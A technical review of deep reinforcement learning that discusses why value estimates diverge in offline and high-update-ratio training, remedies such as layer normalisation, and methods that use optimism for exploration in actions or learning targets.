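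Yue and colleagues predicted both whether and when a run with plain gradient steps would diverge. In a network with two layers of weights, multiplying the parameters by c multiplies both the estimates, Q, and the kernel by c². The estimates then grow at a rate proportional to Q², so 1/Q falls in a straight line and Q reaches infinity after a finite number of steps. They fitted a line to 1/Q over steps 450 to 500 of one run and extrapolated it to zero at step 605. The run's estimates became undefined at that step.

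Here a real network diverged without bound on a standard benchmark, through the same mechanism as in the linear examples. Brandfonbrener and Bruna's guarantee for homogeneous networks does not cover this case, because it requires on-policy data. However, the setting was harsher than usual practice, with no target network and nothing to keep the policy close to the data.

The theory predicts that with Adam, the parameters grow linearly with the number of steps t, and the estimates grow as t^L, where L is the number of layers. In experiments with three-layer networks, the estimates did grow roughly as t^3.

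Divergence also depends on how much of each trajectory the dataset contains. If it contains whole trajectories, the next state's value is usually updated too, which limits growth just as following a real trajectory does in the linear case. Yue and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, so most next states were no longer updated. Values then diverged in every algorithm they tried, including those designed to keep the policy near the data or the estimates low. Each algorithm scored only about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks.

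Their remedy is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that, for each input, they have mean zero and a standard variance. Far from the data, an ordinary network with rectified units is nearly linear, so an update at one point can have its largest effect on distant points. In a two-dimensional illustration, an update at (0.1, 0.2) had about 4.5 times as much effect at (4, 4) as at the updated point. With LayerNorm, the effect was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

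On the 1% datasets, LayerNorm raised the total score of CQL, which deliberately keeps value estimates low, from 50 to 300. It raised the score of TD3+BC, which adds imitation of the recorded actions to TD3, from 70 to 228. On the full datasets it made little difference. In six maze tasks, adding LayerNorm to diff-QL raised the average score at the end of training from 29.6 to 80.8. The gain was smaller, from 75.4 to 87.4, when each run was scored at its best point in training, so most of the improvement came from preventing collapses late in training.

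### Many updates per transition

Agents that interact with their environment can have the same problem if they make too many updates on too little data. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. It was 1/4 in the Atari experiments, and later work raised it to 8 or 32 to learn more from each transition. Agents trained at these higher ratios often stopped learning, and earlier researchers thought the agents were overfitting their first experiences.

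*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker et al., 2024) tested the overfitting explanation by collecting 1,000 random transitions in a simple task and training SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates before collecting more data. The value estimates became enormous even on those transitions, whereas overfitting would have made them accurate there. More updates also led to slower learning afterwards, though many runs recovered once new data had corrected the values. When the policy was forced to stay near recorded actions during the initial training, the estimates grew much less, though still too much. This suggests that untested actions are the main trigger. The growth also coincided with large values in Adam's running averages of past gradients, which Hussing and colleagues suspect amplified it.

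SAC already corrects for the maximum's bias in the usual way, by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, but that did not prevent this growth, which responded to a different remedy. In one task, hopper-hop, a stabilised agent learned better with a single critic, apparently because taking the minimum made its value estimates too low.

The stabilised agent divides the output vector of the critic's last hidden layer by its length. If f is the resulting vector and w the weights of the final layer, the estimate is w·f and cannot exceed the length of w. During the initial training on 1,000 transitions, this stopped the growth completely. On 15 control tasks, with ten runs each, the agent clearly outperformed ordinary SAC at ratios of 8 and 32. At a ratio of 8, its average score roughly matched that of SAC at a ratio of 32 with periodic network resets, the standard remedy at the time.

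The difference was greatest in tasks that simulate a dog with many joints. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalised critic learned well even with one update per step. With normalisation, scores still fell slightly when the number of updates per step rose from 8 to 32. Resetting the actor recovered much of that drop, so some of the problem lay outside the critic's values.

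### What normalisation can and cannot guarantee

Linear features give some idea of why normalisation works. If every feature vector has length 1, then φ(s′)·φ(s) is at most 1, and an update at s never raises the next state's value by more than it raises the value of s. In the two-state example, normalising the features 1 and 2 turns both into 1, and θ converges. (The two states then also have the same value, whatever their rewards.)

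This prevents single transitions from causing divergence, but not combinations of them. Suppose an agent updates two states with features (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6) equally often. These lead respectively to states with features (0, −1) and (0, 1), which the agent never updates, and all rewards are zero. If θ = (0, y) and γ = 0.9, the two estimates are −0.6y and 0.6y, and their targets are −0.9y and 0.9y. The average update increases y by 0.18αy, so y diverges although every feature vector has length 1. This happens because two similar states lead to very different ones.

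*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that normalisation limits how strong this effect can be. Adding a vector v to the final weights changes the values of the current and next state by amounts a and b, and the average of γab − a² drives growth in that direction. For a given b, γab − a² is at most γ²b²/4, which it reaches at a = γb/2. With normalised features, b² is at most ‖v‖² whatever the sampling distribution, so a penalty on the final weights with a strength above γ²/4 always outweighs this growth. In the example, a penalty above 0.18 is enough.

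Their theorem extends this to wide networks with LayerNorm, where nonlinearity has less effect as the width grows. With suitable penalties and a fixed sampling distribution, temporal-difference learning then converges without a target network, even off-policy. But at γ = 0.99, the penalty on the final weights has to be about 0.245 if the last activation does not amplify its input. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for linear methods requires about as much regularisation in the tabular case, with a similar drawback.

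In practice, Gallici and colleagues needed far less than the theorem requires. A small penalty together with LayerNorm stabilised Baird's star, and LayerNorm accounted for most of the effect. LayerNorm alone was enough in all their other environments. The theorem does not cover those runs, because they had no penalty and the behaviour policy kept changing.

Their algorithm, PQN, removes the target network and the large replay buffer. It collects data from many copies of the environment at once, trains on the data immediately and uses averages of multi-step returns as targets. On ten Atari games it outscored Double DQN after the same number of frames, with 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million. On all 57 games, with three runs each, it reached human-level scores in 40. It needed about 100 million more frames than Rainbow, a much more complex relative of DQN, to reach the same median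 score, but training took hours per game instead of days. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and likewise says that PQN's stability makes the target network unnecessary.

Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions to PQN made training about six times slower and did not change its final performance. Replay was critical to the original DQN, so what an agent needs to be stable depends on the rest of its design. LayerNorm and multi-step targets both improved PQN's scores substantially. These comparisons measure how well the agent played, but a higher score does not establish that its value estimates were more accurate.

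### Growth that takes longer than the experiment

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 runs at high update ratios on five simulated control tasks. Most used SAC with critics 2,048 units wide and no normalisation, a setup chosen to make divergence common enough to study. The program stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average estimate exceeded 10⁶ in size.

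| Task | Critic | Updates per step | Length in steps | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Wide | 4 | 80,000 | 31 of 64 |
| Ant | Wide | 4 | 80,000 | 11 of 32 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid | Wide | 4 | 80,000 | 0 of 40 |
| Walker2d | Wide | 16 | 30,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Walker2d | Standard, 256 units | 16 | 40,000 | 0 of 24 |
| Walker2d, new seeds | Wide | 4 | 80,000 | 17 of 32 |
| Walker2d, same new seeds | Wide with LayerNorm | 4 | 80,000 | 0 of 32 |

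The same algorithm can therefore look safe or unusable, depending on the task and the network's size. The standard critics also used smaller training batches, so width alone may not explain the difference.

Early growth in the estimates partly predicted which runs would be stopped first. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the estimates rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In pairs of runs, the one with the faster rise was stopped first in 78% of cases on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, the estimates in the Walker2d runs that were later stopped still had to grow by a median factor of 122 before stopping. The growth slowed over time on a logarithmic scale, as one would expect if Adam turns exponential growth into polynomial growth.

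LayerNorm prevented all the stops on Walker2d, but returns were lower with it. In the 15 pairs of runs where neither critic was stopped, the median return was 84.8 with LayerNorm and 251.7 without. Trained agents score in the thousands on this task, so LayerNorm may only have slowed early learning. Its effect on performance evidently depends on the setting, since it helped in PQN and on small datasets.

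A run that finishes without diverging might have diverged if it had continued. Of the 33 Walker2d runs in the first group that were never stopped, 30 still had rising estimates at the end, and 18 had already reached the level at which another run was stopped. A few dozen runs also cannot rule out rare failures. None of the 32 runs with LayerNorm was stopped, but this is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%.

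Stopping rules that trigger only at very large values also miss slower damage. Bu and colleagues continued one HalfCheetah run, at 16 updates per step, to 200,000 steps. Its estimates rose above 1,000 and its return fell to less than half its best level, but the program never stopped it.

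## Experiments with optimistic exploration in neural networks

Value estimates in neural networks can grow out of control even when nobody adds optimism. A designer can add optimism by using optimistic values only to choose actions, which changes the data the agent collects. The designer can also put these values in the learning target, and each update then passes them on to earlier states.

### High starting values fade during training

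When an agent stores its values in a table, high initial values are enough to make it try everything. A designer can also give a neural network high initial values by raising the bias of its last layer, which lifts all its outputs. Rashid and colleagues did this with ten small networks and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the networks gave very different values, so a designer can't rely on the values of untried actions staying high.

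This is why the OPIQ algorithm adds its count bonus, C/(N + 1)^M, outside the network, where N is the number of visits. The neural-network version uses one constant, C_action, when choosing actions and another, C_bootstrap, for the next state's estimates in the target. It also adds a bonus of β/√N to the reward.

An agent that learns from images rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so OPIQ compresses each state into a short code and counts visits to the code. If the code is too coarse, new states share codes with states already visited and get no bonus. If it is too fine, almost every state is counted as new, even where the network's estimates are already reliable.

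The simplest test is a chain of 100 states. The agent starts near the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001, while the right end gives a reward of 1. In each state, one of the two actions, chosen at random at the outset, moves the agent right. DQN with only the reward bonus did not reliably find the right end. It did much better when the last layer's bias was also raised to 1, so high starting values can sometimes help, but OPIQ did better still.

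In a maze with a single reward of 10 at the goal, raising the bias had very little effect. Only OPIQ found the goal within a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms in 50 million frames, significantly more than the other methods. Rashid and colleagues ran only four seeds per method on this game, and they chose the best settings for each method from the results.

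### Acting on disagreement between estimates

Another way to find out what an agent doesn't know is to train several value functions and see where they disagree. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, gave a network ten sets of outputs, which shared their early layers and differed only in their random starting weights. The agent takes the action with the highest

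mean of the ten estimates + 0.1 × their standard deviation.

The bonus is small. If the estimates for one action have a standard deviation 1 larger than those for another, the agent prefers the first action only if its mean estimate is less than 0.1 below the other's. The targets contain no bonus, but each set of outputs learns from its own estimate of the next state, so disagreement about later states can still spread back to earlier ones.

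Chen and colleagues compared four methods on 49 Atari games, with 40 million frames and two runs per game. Their method had the highest score in 30 games. The most informative comparison is with a method that used the same ten sets of outputs but chose actions by majority vote, without a bonus. The bonus improved on voting overall, but not on the five games with sparse rewards, where each of the two methods came first in two games. Exploration should matter most in those games, but five games with two runs each are too few to show whether the bonus helps there. Each score was the best average over any 100 consecutive episodes, so it would not fall if the agent later got worse.

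### A separate value function for exploration

A reward bonus has two drawbacks when a single value function learns both the task and where to explore. The agent's policy is wrong for the task until the bonus fades, and the bonus changes faster than the value function can learn. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) show the first problem in a 40 × 40 grid world in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. Double DQN soon learned the best route, but with a bonus added to its rewards, it kept exploring instead.

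The DEEP method trains two value functions on the same stored data. One learns only from the task's rewards and the other only from an exploration bonus of 1/√N, where N is an approximate count. In tasks with continuous actions, SAC learns the task policy. To act, the agent draws 64 candidate actions from this policy and samples one of them, with much higher probability for those with high exploration values.

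The exploration values have to change quickly, because a place stops being new once the agent has been there. DEEP therefore updates them twice per step with a high learning rate, refreshes the target network after every step and recalculates old bonuses whenever it uses them. Whitney and colleagues warn that Q-learning with function approximation tends to diverge when updated this aggressively on so little new data. They use two safeguards:

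- The targets are those of Double DQN, but with a soft choice of the next action in place of a strict maximum.
- The algorithm clips every target to the range of possible exploration values, which is 0 to 100 for γ = 0.99.

Clipping probably accounts for most of the safeguards' effect. The target network is only two updates behind the current one, so double estimation can remove little of the bias. Whitney and colleagues report no runs without the safeguards, so we can't tell from their experiments how much each one contributes.

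The same targets also contain deliberate optimism. In place of the learned value Q of the next action, DEEP uses

wQ + (1 − w) × 100, with w = √( N/(N + c) ),

where c is a small constant. An untried action therefore has the value 100. If Q = 20, the value used is about 43 when N = c and 20.4 when N = 99c.

This optimism is less risky in the exploration values than it would be in the task's values. If all the exploration values were stuck at the limit of 100, the agent would have no preference among its 64 candidates and would simply follow its task policy.

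Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks and on harder versions in which the agent starts further from success and rewards are sparse. With eight seeds each, DEEP matched or slightly beat plain SAC on the original tasks and learned much faster on the harder ones. Adding the bonus to SAC's rewards, instead of using DEEP, made SAC significantly worse on two of the four original tasks. On the harder versions, adding the bonus helped on two and hurt on two.

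A further experiment tested whether having two value functions is enough to produce the benefit. SAC learned separate values for the task and the bonus but trained a single policy on their sum. This never did better than adding the bonus to the reward, so separate value functions alone are not enough. The experiment does not isolate the effect of separate policies, because DEEP's exploration values also adapt much faster.

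DEEP does not always explore better than SAC. In a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, SAC's random movements found the goal sooner.

### Acting on a high estimate and learning from a low one

SAC and TD3 learn from the lower of two critics' estimates. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) argues that this pessimism can stop an agent from exploring. If the low estimate has a false peak, the policy settles there and its random variation shrinks, so the agent rarely tries the actions that would expose the error. SAC and TD3 also explore equally in opposite directions, although past policies have usually already explored one of them.

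Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) keeps the lower estimate for learning but explores with

mean of the two critics + k × half the difference between them,

where k sets the degree of optimism. For estimates of 10 and 14, the agent learns from 10 but explores with 16 if k = 2. With k = 1, this formula gives the higher of the two estimates, and with k = −1 the lower.

OAC does not search for the action with the highest such value. It shifts the mean of the current policy in the direction in which the value rises, and limits the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the limit is δ and the action is a single number, the shift is always

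√(2δ) × the policy's standard deviation,

however steeply the value rises. Enormous estimates therefore cannot push the exploring policy further from the learned one. They can still point it in the wrong direction. The optimistic value never enters a target, so it affects the critics only through the data.

Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on five simulated movement tasks. The hardest was Humanoid, in which a human-like body learns to run. With four training steps per iteration, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 on this task and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). OAC was somewhat better on Ant and about equal on Walker, and the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to rank the two. Individual runs of OAC were about as stable as those of SAC.

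Another experiment isolated the effect of optimism by shifting the policy towards actions with a high lower estimate. This did worse than OAC on Humanoid but about as well, or only slightly worse, on the other tasks. Optimism therefore made a clear difference only on Humanoid.

*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes OAC's limit on how far exploration can move from the learned policy, and instead corrects the bias that the resulting unusual data introduce into the policy's updates. *Careful at Estimation and Bold at Exploration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also explores much further from the policy than OAC does. Its Greedy Actor-Critic samples a few dozen actions from a wide range around the policy's mean and favours those with high values under the higher of two critics' estimates. The critics still learn from the lower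 estimate.

Greedy Actor-Critic scored about 8,000 on Humanoid after three million steps, well above OAC, SAC and TD3 in the same comparison. On simpler tasks such as Hopper, it did about as well as the other methods. A range of seven standard deviations on either side of the mean worked well, while a much narrower one performed terribly. So the range doesn't always need a tight limit, at least when the targets remain pessimistic.

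### How much pessimism the target needs

A different approach is to make the target itself less pessimistic. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best degree of optimism differs between tasks and changes during training. Their method, TOP, therefore keeps adjusting it. As *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) explains, TOP values actions at

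mean of the critics + β × their standard deviation,

with β equal to either −1 or 0, and uses the same β in the target and for training the actor. The choice is a bandit problem, in which the algorithm learns from the returns of past episodes which β works better.

TOP's "optimistic" setting is just the mean of the critics' estimates. For estimates of 10 and 14, it gives 12, the pessimistic setting gives about 9.2 (using the unbiased standard deviation, which is √2 times half the difference), and the usual rule of taking the lower estimate gives 10. TOP therefore varies the amount of pessimism but never raises a target above the average estimate.

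Moskovitz and colleagues report that TOP outperformed methods with a fixed degree of optimism on several continuous control tasks. But returns may be a poor guide for choosing β. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Walker and Ant benefit from moderate pessimism, but that a bandit failed to find it. On these tasks, an immediate rise in the return did not seem to go with better learning overall. The paper's own method, which estimates the critics' bias after every update and adjusts the pessimism to reduce it, was more stable than the bandit.

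Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, drop the pessimism altogether. Their algorithm, BRO, builds on SAC and uses the mean of two critics in the target. Its critics have about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number, and it relies on LayerNorm, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and periodic resets for stability. A separate optimistic actor collects the data, but as in OAC, the optimistic values do not enter the target.

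On 40 control tasks with ten seeds each, BRO clearly outperformed SAC and TD3. Nauman and colleagues then changed one component at a time on a subset of tasks. The three most damaging changes were going back to the lower of the two estimates, using a smaller critic, and making fewer updates per step. Removing the optimistic actor reduced performance by only about 10%, so BRO gained more from dropping pessimism than from adding optimism.

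However, the mean is not safe with every network. The table compares three critic architectures on tasks with a simulated dog, all trained with BRO's other components.

| Critic | Final return | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with LayerNorm | 763.5 | 58 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

The plain network's average estimate was more than 700 times its final return. All three cases used the optimistic actor, so the comparison cannot show whether it contributed to the growth. The second row also shows that moderate estimates do not guarantee good performance.

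Optimistic exploration mattered less as the critics grew, helping at about one and five million parameters but not at 26 million. Nauman and colleagues suggest that large networks make specialised techniques like this one less necessary. These tasks may also need little directed exploration, since SAC can already learn many of them.

### Optimism in acting and in the target

The designs differ mainly in which estimates they use for learning.

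| Method | Choosing actions | Learning target |
|---|---|---|
| OPIQ | Estimate plus count bonus | Estimate plus count bonus, and a reward bonus |
| Q-ensemble with upper bounds | Mean plus 0.1 standard deviations | Ordinary estimate |
| DEEP, task values | Exploration values choose among the task policy's actions | Lower of two estimates |
| DEEP, exploration values | As above | Optimistic estimate, clipped |
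| OAC | Shift towards a high estimate | Lower of two estimates |
| Greedy Actor-Critic | Higher of two estimates | Lower of two estimates |
| TOP | Mean or a lower estimate | The same estimate |
| BRO | High estimate, through a separate actor | Mean of two estimates |

Most of these methods keep deliberate optimism out of the values that determine the final policy. The best evidence for this choice comes from DEEP's experiments, where adding the bonus to SAC's rewards hurt performance on four of the eight tasks. The OAC and BRO experiments show that acting optimistically can help, but neither paper tests whether an optimistic target would be harmful.

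By contrast, when Rashid and colleagues removed the count bonus from the next-state values in OPIQ's target, results varied more between seeds on the chain and in Montezuma's Revenge, and the maze agent's rewards became less stable. This version kept the reward bonus, so its target was still somewhat optimistic. When they instead removed the reward bonus, the maze results were significantly worse than those of the other versions, although in theory that bonus is needed only when rewards or transitions are random.

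A likely reason is that these tasks reward the agent only after a long sequence of correct actions. A bonus used only for acting encourages the agent to try a new action once it is in the right state, but does not guide it to that state. Optimism in the target can spread back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 for an action 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 in the current state, once enough updates have carried it back.

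The amount of optimism in the target can be small. In the maze, the best settings were C_action = 100 and C_bootstrap = 0.01, the lowest value tried for the target. An untried action therefore got 10,000 times as much optimism during action selection as in the target. On the chain, the best value was 1 for both, so this ratio does not hold in general.

Keeping optimism out of the target does not guarantee stability either, because optimism still changes the data. In Wiering's example, a positive θ grows when the agent stays in state A for more than five updates per episode. If we add a count bonus that makes the agent try all ten actions in A equally often, the agent will make ten updates in A for each one in B, and θ will grow. But with γ = 0.9, the estimated value of leaving exceeds that of staying by 0.45θ, so once θ is more than about 2.2 times the largest possible bonus, the agent leaves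 at once and θ shrinks. A bonus of limited size therefore cannot cause unlimited growth here. A bonus based on disagreement between critics has no built-in limit, because the disagreement can grow with the estimates.

Recent work mostly continues to separate the two roles. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an exploring policy that is used only to sample actions. This policy is optimistic in that it favours high estimates of reward and low estimates of a safety cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) extends OAC to constrained problems. It first chooses a direction for the shift, then a step length that keeps the expected cost within its limit. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) likewise allows the estimate that trains the actor to differ from the one in the target.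 *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) uses an ensemble but no upper bounds, and trains the actor on sampled critics, an approach similar to Thompson sampling.

Theoretical work still adds optimism to the target. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a critic with bonuses and clipped values is optimistic for every state and action with high probability. The proof depends on the linear structure of the problem, so it does not cover neural networks. With a neural network, an optimistic target may be too low for some untried actions and far too high for others.
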